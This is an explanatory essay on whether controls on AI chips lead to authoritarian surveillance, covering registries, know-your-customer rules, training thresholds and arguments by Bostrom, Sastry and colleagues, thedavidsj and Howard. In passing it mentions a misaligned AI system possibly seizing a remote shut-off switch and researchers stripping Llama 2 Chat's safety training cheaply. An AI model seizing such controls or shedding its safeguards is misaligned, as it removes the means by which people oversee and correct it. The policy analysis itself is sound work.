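# The objection that controls on AI computing power lead to authoritarian rule

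## What controls on AI chips are, and why some fear a surveillance state

Controls on AI chips are laws or technical features that let a government track, restrict or stop the use of the specialised processors used for modern artificial intelligence. Policy researchers call this approach "compute governance", where "compute" means computing power. Some controls already exist. The United States, for example, has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since 2022. Others are only proposals, and the most ambitious would stop anyone from training an AI system above a set size. Critics argue that a government would have to monitor what people do with their computers to enforce such rules, or would gradually start to, and some expect this to lead to authoritarian rule.

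How justified this fear is depends on the control, because controls differ greatly in what they reveal and about whom.

### What the chips do

An AI chip is a processor that does a great many multiplications and additions at once. Nvidia's H100, the usual example, cost $34,000 when it was released in 2022, according to *What you need to know about AI chips*, an overview by Epoch AI, a research group that collects data on the industry. The five largest designers had shipped roughly 20 million AI chips by late 2025. Because chips differ in performance, analysts count them in H100-equivalents, the number of H100s that would have the same total performance.

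AI chips are used for both training and inference. In training, the chips process a huge body of text or images and adjust the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its output, until its predictions improve. In inference, the chips run the finished model, for example to compute a reply to a user's question. The difference matters for surveillance because inference handles the private questions of everyone who uses a chatbot, and an official who could read that traffic would learn about those people. An official who counts the largest training runs learns about the few companies that carry them out.

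Training a leading AI model takes more arithmetic than any single chip could do in a practical amount of time. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers* puts the training of xAI's Grok 4 at about 5 × 10^26 operations, which would take a 2024 iPad Pro some 400,000 years. An A100, the data-centre chip that Nvidia sold before the H100, performs about 3 × 10^14 operations per second and would still need more than 50,000 years. A hundred thousand A100s would finish in a little over six months if they shared the work perfectly.

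The chips have to exchange data rapidly, so companies pack them close together, 72 to a cabinet in one standard Nvidia design. Such a cabinet draws over 100 kilowatts, about ten times as much as one in an ordinary data centre, and the cooling equipment outside the building is large enough to show up in satellite images. On 28 May 2026 the largest site, Meta's Prometheus, had computing power equivalent to about 760,000 H100 chips, by Epoch AI's count. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* lists the Anthropic-Amazon site at New Carlisle at about 1,037 megawatts, more than the city of San Diego draws on average.

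Buildings of this size are hard to hide, which is one reason governments find chips easier to control than data or algorithms. But a satellite image does not show who is using the chips inside or for what, and Epoch AI says it often cannot be sure who the users are. Most of the controls below are attempts to get this information.

### From sales reports to a cap on training

The table lists the controls roughly in order of how much they limit what a chip's owner may do, from least to most.

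| Control | Whom the watcher observes, and what the watcher learns |
|---|---|
| Sales reporting | The regulator watches chipmakers and learns how many chips each customer bought. |
| Know-your-customer rule (KYC) | Sellers and cloud companies watch their large customers and learn who they are, and sometimes what they want the chips for. |
| Export licence | The government watches exporters and foreign buyers and learns where a shipment is going and for what stated use. |
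| Registration of data centres | The regulator watches the owners of large sites and learns where the chips stand and how many there are. |
| Location check | The regulator watches individual chips and learns roughly where each one is. |
| Inspection of workloads | An inspector watches operators and their customers and learns what kind of job the chips are doing or, in the most thorough version, reads the code and data. |
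| Remote shut-off | Whoever holds the switch watches the operator and need learn only whether the chips are running. |
| Cap on training | The regulator watches AI developers and learns the size of every large training run. |

A control's strictness doesn't determine how much it reveals about users. Inspection can reveal the most, even though it doesn't stop anyone from using a chip by itself. A shut-off switch can block all use without revealing anything about users.

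Proposals for know-your-customer (KYC) checks on computing power vary widely in how much they would control. Banks first adopted such checks against money laundering, as *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) recounts. Egan and Heim (2023), in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*, proposed them for companies that rent out chips. Rented chips stay in the provider's building, so the provider can meter their use and suspend access at any time. As *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) summarises the scheme, the provider adds up chip-hours (one chip running for one hour) and raises a warning when a customer reaches a set fraction of a legal threshold, without opening the customer's data or code. The US executive order of October 2023 set its reporting threshold at 10^26 operations, which would take over 90 million chip-hours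 on A100s, far more than any household could use. The scheme in *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* goes much further. It would log access to large-scale compute under the user's identity and could allow only approved users the amounts that frontier training needs.

But a customer whom one provider turns away can split the job among several, so regulators have a reason to want providers to pool their records.

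Registration places more requirements on owners than on users. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) notes that the same executive order required AI companies to report large data centres and to notify the government before a frontier training run. A fuller registry, like the kind discussed in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (2026), would track the chips themselves, recording who possesses them and each time one is transferred or scrapped.

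Export licences have been used the longest, with mixed results. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers had brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025. The median estimate, 660,000, would be about a third of all the AI computing power in the country. Smuggling on that scale explains the interest in checking where chips end up. The Chip Security Act in the US Congress has this aim, according to Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026).

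*Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* describes a way to check a chip's location using the speed of light. A server at a known place sends the chip a cryptographic challenge and times the reply. If signals travel through cable at 200,000 kilometres per second, a round trip of 10 milliseconds means the chip is within 1,000 kilometres of the server. A cheat can add delay to make the chip seem farther away, but cannot make it seem nearer. The regulator learns roughly where the chip is, but nothing about what it is computing. However, current chips lack the mechanism, and manufacturers cannot add it to many of the chips already in use, so regulators could not check those chips this way for as long as they remain in service.

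Inspectors can also start with signs of a workload that are visible from outside. *To Govern AI, We Must Govern Compute* (Heim, Anderljung and Belfield, 2024) points out that chips serving customers need constant internet traffic, while chips training a model mostly read data stored on site. *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (2026) offers a classifier for detecting training from telemetry, the measurements hardware produces as it runs, and describes it as a minimally invasive option for regulators. But inspectors cannot distinguish AI training from a climate simulation by power draw alone, and *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* reports that classifiers lose accuracy when a developer spreads training over several providers. An inspector who insists on certainty will therefore want to examine the workload itself.

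One of the strictest controls is a "start switch" for the riskiest training runs, sketched by Heim and colleagues. It would work only if several parties signed with their cryptographic keys, much as some nuclear weapons need more than one authorised person to unlock them. Plan A, a July 2026 proposal by the AI Futures Project for a US-China agreement, would eventually let either government halt the chips at any time, according to *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*, an essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten. A cap on training would forbid runs above a threshold such as 10^26 operations, rather than only requiring paperwork for them.

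### Intrusion, capture and expansion

People who warn that chip controls could lead to a "surveillance state" can mean any of three things, and a good reply to one may not answer the others.

The most literal complaint is that the controls themselves monitor private activity. Its strength depends on what data a mechanism collects. The complaint is weak against a chip registry, which records who owns chips and how many. It is much stronger against workload inspection, since chips that serve a chatbot process its users' conversations. Heim and colleagues, who favour compute governance, concede that giving more parties access to sensitive information raises the chance of leaks.

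The fear of capture is that whoever holds the control will abuse it, for instance by denying chips to a political opponent's company or switching off a rival's data centre. This requires no snooping, so better privacy technology would not prevent it. Dividing the power might help, through courts or through a switch that needs several keys. A case from June 2026 shows how fast a discretionary power can work. The US Commerce Department's export-control bureau restricted foreign access to a leading AI model in a private letter, and the model went offline within a day. ChinaTalk, a policy newsletter and podcast, attributed this to an apparent worry about jailbreaks (tricks that get a model past its safeguards) and a phone call from the head of Amazon. This does not prove abuse, since the worry may have been sound, but a critic of capture will ask who could have contested a private letter in time.

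Some critics also predict that a narrow control will expand to cover ordinary computers and their users. They have a technical argument for this as well as a political one. Epoch AI finds that the performance a buyer gets per dollar has doubled about every 2.5 years. If that continues, the raw computation of a $34,000 H100 will cost around $2,100 ten years after its release, the price of a good laptop. Better algorithms also reduce the computation needed for any given ability. A control that starts with giant data centres would therefore have to cover smaller and smaller machines to keep the same ability from people who would misuse it.

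Whether the controls must expand depends on what makes AI dangerous. If the danger comes from AI that is ahead of everyone else's, the controls can stay limited to the few companies that train the largest models. Heim and colleagues expect those companies to remain few for as long as more compute keeps producing better results. If the danger comes from a fixed level of ability, such as being able to help design a plague, cheap hardware will eventually be enough to reach that level, and the argument that controls must expand is much harder to dismiss.

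### Bostrom's universal surveillance

*The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, is a well-known earlier version of the worry about dangerous things becoming cheap. It compares invention to drawing balls from an urn without being able to put any back. Most balls so far have been white or grey, but a black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Bostrom's hypothesis is that, if technology keeps advancing, devastation will at some point become extremely likely unless the world leaves its "semi-anarchic default condition". In that condition, states cannot reliably stop individuals from committing crimes, no authority can reliably settle the gravest disputes between states, and some people would wreck civilisation even if they suffered greatly for it. Bostrom defines devastation as anything at least as bad as the death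 of 15 per cent of humanity or the loss of over half of world output for more than a decade.

Bostrom's main example is a hypothetical nuclear bomb that anyone could build from glass, metal and a battery. Secrecy would fail because other people would rediscover the method, and restricting the materials would fail because they are everywhere. Deterrence would fail too. Bostrom finds it plausible that more than one person in a million cannot be deterred, which would mean more than 8,000 people in a world of eight billion. The only remedy left is for states to monitor everyone closely enough to stop an attack while it is being prepared.

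To show what this could look like, Bostrom imagined a "freedom tag" that every citizen wears around the neck. Its cameras and microphones upload everything, AI software classifies what the wearer is doing, and suspicious scenes go to an official who can question the wearer or send the police. He calculated that monitoring everyone in the world this way would cost $140 per person per year, or less than 1 per cent of world output.

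Bostrom was not proposing chip controls. He mentions AI as a danger only in passing, because it might push states into a race, and he doubts that watching citizens would help much with dangers of that sort. For threats that depend on scarce equipment, he recommends narrower measures, such as tighter know-your-customer rules for suppliers in biotechnology. Chip controls resemble those measures as long as dangerous AI needs rare chips in enormous buildings. If it ever needs only a laptop, it will be like his example of a weapon made from glass and batteries, and his argument for universal surveillance will apply in full.

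He left open whether the hypothesis was true and whether such surveillance would be worth having overall, and he regarded his argument as one reason among others. Surveillance, he wrote, could help despots to survive rebellions or let an intolerant majority impose its views on everyone. Even an idle system creates a risk of what he called "turnkey totalitarianism", because someone may later switch it on. He suggested that the system might need the consent of several independent parties to operate and might show officials only what they legitimately need, but he left open how likely that was to work. He also thought that a system designed carefully in a calm period might prevent a worse one from being built in a crisis.

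Bostrom warned that preparation takes years and that the danger may come with only days of notice. In 2026 AI companies began to argue about timing. OpenAI said in August that it had paused part of its training for two weeks, as Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face*. In September Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called for industry coordination on the pace of progress in his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*. If companies or countries are to slow down together, each will want proof that the others have done so, and chips are among the few things an outsider can count.

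## The 2024 paper that proposed governing compute and listed its dangers

In February 2024 Girish Sastry, Lennart Heim, Haydn Belfield and 16 co-authors published *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, a long case for compute governance that also listed its dangers. They wrote that governments could use control over compute to "entrench authoritarian regimes", so supporters of compute governance themselves raised the critics' central fear early on. Several of the authors worked at OpenAI, a company that such rules would cover. In *Computing Power and the Governance of AI*, a summary of the paper, Heim, Anderljung and colleagues called it healthy for readers to suspect bias for that reason.

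### Four properties and three uses

AI developers need data, algorithms, skilled people and compute. Sastry and colleagues argue that four properties make compute the easiest of these to regulate.

Large stocks of AI chips are detectable because of the power and cooling they need. Chips are also excludable, meaning whoever holds one can stop others from using it. Algorithms lack this property, as the US government learned in the 1970s when it tried and failed to restrict RSA encryption. Chips are quantifiable, since an inspector can count them and look up their speed. They also come from very few suppliers. TSMC in Taiwan makes most of the world's advanced AI chips, using lithography machines that only the Dutch company ASML builds.

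By the same tests, researchers are a poor target for governance, and according to the paper, privacy and freedom of thought rightly limit how far a state may govern them. Counting chips is appealing partly because it doesn't require watching people.

A government could use these properties for visibility, allocation or enforcement. Visibility means knowing who is building what, through the reports and registries described above. Allocation means steering compute towards some projects and away from others. A government might subsidise chips for medical research, or buy a large reserve and release it slowly to change the pace of the whole field. Enforcement means stopping forbidden uses. In one sketch, each chip carries a digital licence that the regulator renews periodically, and the chip slows down or stops if the licence expires. Allocation and enforcement both depend on excludability, the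 property that worries critics who fear capture.

### The dangers on the authors' own list

The first danger on the list is intrusion on personal privacy. People bank, organise politically and look up their illnesses on computers, so a record of what a computer did can expose its user. Sastry and colleagues worry about cloud companies reporting on their customers, and they call naive monitoring of workloads potentially disastrous for privacy and human rights. They also note that most of their proposals involve monitoring corporate developers rather than consumers.

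Leaks of commercial and strategic information also intrude on companies. A regulator who collects training reports would know how far every leading developer had got, and spies would want that knowledge. An official who moved to a rival firm could take it along without copying any files. Such leaks could defeat the purpose of the rules by helping others build the same models sooner.

The economic danger is related to the fear that controls will expand. Digital industries grew quickly partly because nobody had to ask permission to compute. In the paper, an imagined sceptic objects that a know-your-customer threshold may be high today but will cover a sizeable part of the AI industry, without any change to the rule, once ordinary firms use that much compute.

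The paper describes the risk of regulatory capture and concentrated power almost as a critic would. Companies may turn the regulator against their competitors, and states with centralised power have used it to suppress dissent. Hackers or a misaligned AI system might seize control of a remote shut-off switch. Even a start switch that requires several key-holders to agree gives each of them a veto over technical progress.

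Sastry and colleagues list one more group of problems under effectiveness, though critics could fairly list it under expansion. AlphaFold 2, which predicts the shapes of proteins better than human experts can, took fewer than 10^23 operations to train. Researchers removed the safety training from Meta's Llama 2 Chat with one GPU and $200. Rules for giant data centres don't cover work on this scale. Sastry and colleagues conclude that governments need other policies for it and advise against extending the chip rules to all computers.

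### Would the guardrails bind a government?

The paper proposes five guardrails, and the most important for ordinary users is to exclude small-scale computing and non-AI chips. It estimates that data-centre AI chips made up less than 1 per cent of high-end chips in 2022 and about one in 400,000 of all chips. Governments currently have a selfish reason to keep this exemption, since monitoring laptops would be enormously expensive and would catch no frontier training. That reason weakens as laptops improve. The paper concedes that consumer and AI hardware may become harder to separate and says governments may then have to rely more on other tools, but nothing obliges them to follow that advice.

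Sastry and colleagues cite the US executive order of October 2023 as an example of rules confined to industrial-scale computing. But the order also required reports on models trained on biological sequence data with more than 10^23 operations, a thousandth of its general threshold.

The paper also recommends that regulators use methods that preserve privacy. In the best case, a chip would send the regulator a single bit that means "compliant" or "not compliant". If engineers could build that limit into the hardware, it might restrain a government more reliably than a promise, because officials cannot read data that never leaves the machine. However, these methods are immature. In the paper's sketch of a chip with a licence, new rules arrive as remote firmware updates, so whoever controls the updates might also be able to loosen the privacy limits.

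Controls on chips apply before anyone has done harm. The paper therefore proposes reserving them for harms so large that nobody could pay compensation afterwards, such as catastrophes and threats to national security. I doubt this principle would do much to restrain an unwilling government, since governments decide what threatens national security and often keep their reasons secret. A statute that listed the harms would be a firmer limit.

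The paper recommends reviewing every threshold and list of controlled chips at least once a year. Legislators can make these reviews mandatory, as US law already does for the list of controlled dangerous pathogens and toxins, which officials must review at least every two years. A required review would not, however, force a government to relax any control. A stricter rule would make controls expire unless the legislature renewed them, but the paper does not propose this.

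The remaining guardrail, legal safeguards, could help enforce the other four. A statute could limit which controls a regulator may use, what information it may demand and from whom. The paper also recommends public consultation, protection for whistle-blowers, internal inspectors, court review and public reports. It recommends putting these in statute "if possible", but notes that regulators also need flexibility. Such safeguards can constrain a government that obeys its courts, but they would do little in a country whose ruler can dismiss the judges.

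### What a threshold means in chips

Lawmakers usually exempt small users by setting a training-compute threshold, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), the basic arithmetic steps of training. They place duties only on models that took more. In *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024), Heim and Koessler recommend using the threshold as a first filter to select models for notification and testing. The test results would then inform what precautions the developer must take.

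The EU's AI Act presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP. That was still the threshold on 27 July 2026, according to the European Commission's *Article 51* page. The developer must notify the EU's AI Office within two weeks, according to the law firm Pinsent Masons, but may argue that its model is an exception. It must also assess risks and report serious incidents. People who chat with the model don't have to register anything. Donald Trump revoked the US order, with its threshold of 10^26, in January 2025.

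The output of a single chip gives a sense of whom such thresholds cover. An H100 performs at most about 990 trillion operations a second in the number format that Sastry and colleagues use for their estimate. Chips spend much of a training run waiting for data. If 40 per cent of the maximum is useful, one H100 yields about 4 × 10^14 FLOP per second, or 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP a year. Reaching 10^26 FLOP would take about 8,000 H100s running for a year, and reaching the EU's threshold of 10^25 would take about 800. A good gaming card, if it manages 6 × 10^13 useful FLOP per second, would need about 5,300 years to reach the EU's threshold.

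The cost supports the same conclusion. Sastry and colleagues say that renting enough compute for 10^26 operations would cost at least $100 million. But the calculation in their footnote is for a training run the size of GPT-4's, 2 × 10^25 operations. At the same prices, 10^26 operations would cost about $520 million.

Other thresholds are much lower. The EU places lighter duties, covering documentation and copyright, on general-purpose models from 10^23 FLOP, according to Digital Magazin's *GPAI Sicherheitsstandards*. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares eight proposals for international agreements, four of which include numerical thresholds. Their bans start at between 10^24 and 10^27 FLOP, and the strictest proposal would license or monitor training from 10^22. The table shows the same calculation for each threshold.

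| Training compute (FLOP) | Where the threshold appears | H100s needed for a year | Years on one gaming card |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^22 | Strictest proposal for licensing or monitoring | 1 | 5 |
| 10^23 | EU's lighter duties; US reports on biological models | 8 | 53 |
| 10^24 | Lowest proposed ban | 80 | 530 |
| 10^25 | EU's presumption of systemic risk | 800 | 5,300 |
| 10^26 | General US reporting rule, 2023 to 2025 | 8,000 | 53,000 |
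| 10^27 | Highest proposed ban | 80,000 | 530,000 |

Eight H100s fit in a single server and would have cost about $270,000 at the 2022 price, an amount a university laboratory or a small company might pay. So a threshold of 10^23 covers quite different people from one of 10^26. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) warns that even a threshold of 10^24 could burden developers needlessly.

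Thresholds also depend on honest reporting. Neither the EU nor the US set up an independent technical means of checking developers' figures, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*. The US rule for data centres also left a gap, because it applied only to clusters with a peak above 10^20 operations per second, or about 100,000 H100s. A cluster half that size would have fallen outside it and could still have performed 10^26 operations in two months. To close such gaps, a government has to lower the limit on clusters or look more closely at what they run.

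### Whether the threshold must fall

Developers use more compute every year, so a fixed compute threshold covers more of them. But algorithms also improve, which lets developers build equally capable models with less compute and stay below the threshold.

The growth in spending is already visible in the EU. Heim and colleagues counted three or four models above 10^25 FLOP in March 2024. Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, put the number one year later at about 30 and forecast between 103 and 306 by the end of 2028. They assumed that the compute spent on AI would grow about fourfold a year and that developers would keep dividing it between large and small models as they did from 2017 to 2023. They also tried a moving threshold, which covers any model trained with at least a tenth of the compute used in the largest training run so far. Their median forecast is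 that this threshold would cover 14 to 16 models each year.

So a government that wants to watch only the most advanced models should raise its threshold. The European Commission described this as its aim in *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024). The law requires the Commission to amend the threshold "when necessary", and *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* points out that it can do so without full approval from Parliament. It can therefore lower the threshold as easily as raise it. Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025) recommended regular reviews in *Collection of External Scientific Studies on General-Purpose AI Models*. But Bertuzzi (2026) reported in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that, as of April 2026, the Commission had still not committed to an update, although experts and EU governments had urged one.

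The American threshold no longer exists and the European one has not changed, so neither official threshold has been lowered. This counts against the prediction that controls always tighten, but two cases over three years are weak evidence, and neither government was trying to prevent anyone from having a particular ability.

A government with that aim would have to lower its threshold. Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, cites estimates that the compute needed for a given level of ability falls by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. Suppose that training a dangerous model takes 10^26 FLOP today. At the slow rate, a single H100 server could train an equivalent model in a year after a little over six years of progress, and one gaming card could do so after about ten. At the fast rate, the gaming card could do so after less than three years of progress. This extrapolation is crude because it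 ignores the card's limited memory, and nobody knows whether either rate will last.

Restricting compute might slow the fall, because researchers need chips to test new algorithms. But they don't always need many. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025) estimates that developing AdamW, a method for adjusting a model's parameters during training, took 1.76 × 10^19 FLOP. One H100 could do that in about 12 hours.

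Barnett, who works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in Berkeley and wants governments to keep the option of halting AI development, would therefore restrict some research as well. He suggests that officials could keep track of researchers and interview them regularly about their work. If developers learned to spread training over many small clusters, internet providers could look for suspicious data transfers. Both ideas involve monitoring people, and governing chips had seemed less intrusive because it avoided that. Barnett would rather stop dangerous models before anyone trains them, because a model that took 10,000 or more GPUs to train may run on a few. He thinks compute governance would probably stop being feasible once a single consumer GPU is enough for training.

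Sastry and colleagues would not extend the rules to consumer hardware as the threshold falls. They suggest that compute rules may only delay the spread of dangerous abilities, and that society should use the delay, and its largest computers, to build defences against cyberattacks and engineered diseases. This approach leaves gaming cards unregulated and accepts that dangerous models will one day run on them. If the defences are not ready by then, a government that has spent years calling those models catastrophic will have a strong reason to restrict the cards.

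## The argument that AI chips cannot be policed like uranium

Some critics think strict controls on compute could themselves cause a catastrophe by helping someone set up a permanent dictatorship. *Draconian measures can increase the risk of irrevocable catastrophe*, a short essay posted on Substack and the online forum LessWrong, makes this case. Its author, who writes as thedavidsj, says he played a leading role in advising the US government on export controls for AI chips. He accepts that misaligned AI, which pursues goals its makers did not intend, is a real danger, but he thinks the people who are nearly certain of doom have no arguments that justify their confidence.

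### How slowing AI could add risk

thedavidsj argues that the case for slowing AI depends on how governments do it, because some methods carry a catastrophic risk themselves. The essay responds to a common argument that the current pace carries a very large risk of catastrophe, which humanity could reduce by slowing down. On this argument, the benefits would arrive a little later, but the delay hardly matters over cosmic timescales.

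He argues that whoever ran a strict regime over the world's compute would hold great power, because the controls would have to be severe to work and compute is an important resource. Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy (2026), in *The Compute Coalition*, agree that it is important. They expect AI infrastructure to shape the global balance of power and urge democracies to pull ahead while they can. But keeping a register of chips would give much less power than being able to shut them off.

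He adds that abuse is more likely at a time of democratic backsliding, the gradual weakening of courts and other checks on those in power. He takes the backsliding as given, but *Toward Resisting AI-Enabled Authoritarianism*, by Barez, Friend and colleagues, cites a 2024 report that found a "wave of autocratization" in 42 countries. The report is by the V-Dem Institute, which rates how democratic countries are. The paper also collects cases in which surveillance escaped control in established democracies. Dutch members of parliament learned of SyRI, a secret system for scoring people's risk of welfare fraud, only after leaks. The European Court of Human Rights condemned Britain's bulk interception of communications in 2018, but by then the Investigatory Powers Act of 2016 had given such collection a new legal basis.

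These cases concern surveillance of people rather than chips, but they suggest that legal guardrails like those Sastry and colleagues recommend can fail even where courts function, especially when officials invoke national security. National security is also a common reason for controlling chips. However, none of the cases produced a dictatorship.

According to thedavidsj, a permanent authoritarian society "could plausibly be worse than no future at all", because it could contain vast suffering and very little liberty. Many readers will disagree, but the argument does not depend on this judgement. Even if such a society were only half as bad as extinction, a policy that made it much more likely would need a very good justification.

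The argument does need the permanence. Past dictatorships have ended when the ruler died, when soldiers refused orders or when a neighbour invaded. AI could rule out some of these endings if it replaced the soldiers and the informers, and thedavidsj fears that control of the chips would put that capacity in one group's hands. There is a difficulty here that he does not discuss. A cap on training that also bound the government would deny the strongest AI to a would-be dictator along with everyone else. The worst case is a ruler who exempts himself, and that seems easier under a national licensing office than under a treaty whose other members can check. (Existing AI may already be good enough for mass surveillance, in which case a cap would come too late to help with that.)

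He concludes that draconian controls may well create more risk than they prevent, and he personally expects them to create significantly more. He gives no probabilities. An opponent had compared such policies to taking bullets out of a revolver, but he thinks they may add bullets.

He would rather "muddle through". He compares AI with aviation, where investigators learn things from crashes that nobody could have worked out in theory alone, and he doubts that researchers could make AI safe during a pause without seeing it in use. He is assuming that the first serious accidents will be small enough to learn from. Many supporters of a halt want one because they expect those accidents to be too big for that.

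A halt might also backfire without leading to dictatorship. *Some of the ways the IABIED plan can backfire* discusses the halt proposed in the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. It warns that progress towards a ban could put everyone into a "crisis mode" before the ban took effect, and that a prohibition on publishing AI research would also restrict safety research, because the two overlap heavily.

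### What makes uranium easier to control

People who favour heavy controls on chips often point out that governments already control uranium without running police states. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) proposes to treat advanced AI chips "like we treat enriched uranium". Producing either takes intricate manufacturing and large resources, and governments can track both because they are physical. The paper also credits export controls with helping to keep catastrophes from weapons of mass destruction rare.

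thedavidsj thinks the comparison fails because of what each thing is for. Large quantities of uranium have two main uses, making bombs and making electricity. Electricity is a general-purpose technology, but uranium isn't. So inspectors can do all their checking at the enrichment plant and the reactor, and they have something definite to measure there. Most power reactors run on uranium that contains 3 to 5 per cent of the isotope uranium-235, while weapons typically use about 90 per cent. Once the inspectors know that the uranium is going into power stations, they have no reason to ask what anyone does with the electricity.

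Controls on AI chips restrict the general-purpose technology itself. An H100 training a forbidden model is physically the same as one modelling proteins, so inspectors have no physical property to measure, as they do with uranium enrichment. To find out what a chip is for, they have to look at what it is doing and for whom. Nuclear inspectors would be in the same position if they could prevent bombs only by checking what every household used electricity for.

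Chips also differ from uranium in that people can use them remotely, from another country. As *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* notes, US export controls rest on the assumption that someone can verify how a buyer uses the chips after the sale, and can stop restricted parties from renting equivalent compute in the cloud or combining many weaker chips. The controls provide no way to do any of this. A government that starts by controlling where chips go will therefore want to know how people use them.

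But the comparison holds up fairly well for custody, meaning who has the chips and where. Nuclear inspectors keep accounts of material, and a chip registry would do much the same. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) recommends that governments closely track AI chips and require large compute providers to report where their data centres are. Universities and start-ups that own a few chips would get tax incentives or other support for moving them into large data centres, or cheap access to public computing so they needn't own any. Inspectors would then have fewer places to visit, as in the nuclear case, and nobody would have to read a researcher's files. However, more researchers would depend on whoever runs the large centres.

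So the objection is strong against controls on how chips are used but weak against controls on who holds them. thedavidsj seems to agree, at least in part, since he calls some export controls and know-your-customer rules justifiable, though he doesn't say which. Egan and Heim's proposed scheme for metering cloud customers would be a mild example of such a rule.

His most important technical claim is that nobody knows how to identify or prevent only the excessively risky uses of AI chips while preserving privacy and freedom for nearly all other uses. He says he spent many months looking for a way and came to believe that probably none exists. He also says the history of computing offers no meaningful precedent. His view is informed, but the essay doesn't describe the methods he tried or why each failed, so outsiders can't check his search. Engineers are still working on the problem, and the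 United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) describes the aim as verifying developers' claims without exposing their proprietary information. A method that also did this reliably for ordinary users would refute his claim.

### A cloud company with a thousand customers

Suppose a cloud company rents 40,000 H100s to 1,000 customers, and the law forbids training runs above 10^26 FLOP. An AI company, a climate institute and a drug company rent 10,000 chips each. The other 997 customers share the remaining 10,000, or about ten each. An inspector would have to find out whether any customer's training run exceeded the limit.

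The inspector can rule out most customers by looking at their invoices. At the useful speed assumed earlier, a customer with ten H100s would need about 800 years to reach the limit, so the inspector does not need to know anything about that customer's work. A customer with 10,000 chips could reach it in about nine and a half months, so the three large customers need a closer look. The inspector also has to make sure that the small customers are really separate, because together they rent as many chips as the drug company does. That takes identity checks, and possibly records of which customers' chips exchange data with one another.

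An inspector may be able to clear the climate institute fairly easily. Traditional climate models often use 64-bit numbers, which an H100 processes at less than a tenth of the speed it reaches with the 16-bit numbers common in AI training. The number format alone would give the inspector good evidence that the institute was running a simulation. But some weather forecasters now train neural networks on past weather, which is AI training by any technical test.

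The drug company is harder to check. It might be simulating how molecules move, training a model on protein sequences, or secretly training a chatbot for someone else. Distinguishing the simulation from AI training requires measuring the hardware or looking at the code. If the company is training a model, an inspector would need some knowledge of the training data to tell whether it is a protein model or a chatbot, and that data may be the company's most valuable secret.

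| What the inspector wants to know | What the inspector has to see |
|---|---|
| Could this customer have reached the limit? | Chip-hours on the invoice |
| Are several customers really one? | Owners, payments and traffic between their chips |
| Is the job AI training or a simulation? | Number formats, memory and network use, perhaps the code |
| What kind of model is it? | The code and a sample of the training data |
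| Is someone using a finished model to do harm? | What users ask and what the model answers |

The wording of the ban determines how far down the table the inspector must go. If it forbids every training run above 10^26 FLOP, the inspector can stop at the third row, but the drug company's protein model is illegal even if it is harmless. If it forbids only general-purpose models, the drug company can train its model, but only after someone examines its code and data. A narrower ban therefore allows more legitimate work but requires more intrusion. This is the trade-off between freedom and privacy behind thedavidsj's claim, and a crude ban avoids the loss of privacy only because it restricts more freedom.

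The measure in the last row affects far more people than the others because it requires examining the conversations of everyone who uses a finished model. A cap on training doesn't require that, but people can easily overlook the difference when they discuss "chip controls" as a single policy.

### Howard's argument from powerful AI

Jeremy Howard, a co-founder of the AI teaching and research group fast.ai, fears concentrated power for a different reason. The white paper *Frontier AI Regulation* proposed safety standards, and possibly licences, for the most advanced models. In his response, *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment*, Howard (2023) argues that such rules would put the technology in the hands of a few companies and the officials who license them.

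He argues that a general-purpose model is like a computer or a pen, because nobody can guarantee that its owner will never misuse it. So the only way to make a powerful model "safe" is to keep it from the public and offer a restricted service instead, as OpenAI did with GPT-4. But people inside the company still have the full model, which gives them an enormous advantage over everyone else if AI becomes very powerful. They can also use the model to build the next one faster.

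Outsiders would then try anything to get access. Some would steal the model's parameters, which are only numbers and cost almost nothing to copy, or get them through bribery or blackmail. Others would spend the $100 million or so that Howard thought it cost to build a model like GPT-4. Ambitious people would seek jobs at the companies or in the office that grants licences, which he thinks could become the most powerful body in the world. He expects the struggle to end in violence or subjugation, as he says large differences in power have before.

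Howard says explicitly that his argument depends on AI becoming powerful. If progress stalls before AI can threaten society, he writes, the rules would be unnecessary and might let some companies capture a valuable market, a shame that "we can live with". If AI becomes the most powerful technology in history, the rules could be disastrous. The rest of his argument assumes this second case, though he isn't certain it will happen. He cites, as a reason not to hurry, a forecast that put the chance of transformative general AI by 2043 below 1 per cent. His doubt is consistent with his argument because he is asking what the rules would do in the case they are designed for.

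Howard also argues that limits on training would fail unless governments watched all computers. He says gamers own graphics processors that can do the same kind of work and could lend them to a joint training run, as volunteers did for Folding@Home, a project that simulates proteins. Yonadav Shavit, whose 2023 paper proposed ways to verify rules on AI training, wrote that enforcing such rules exhaustively would mean policing citizens' use of their personal computers. He rejected this as unethical, but Howard replies that the rules would not work without it.

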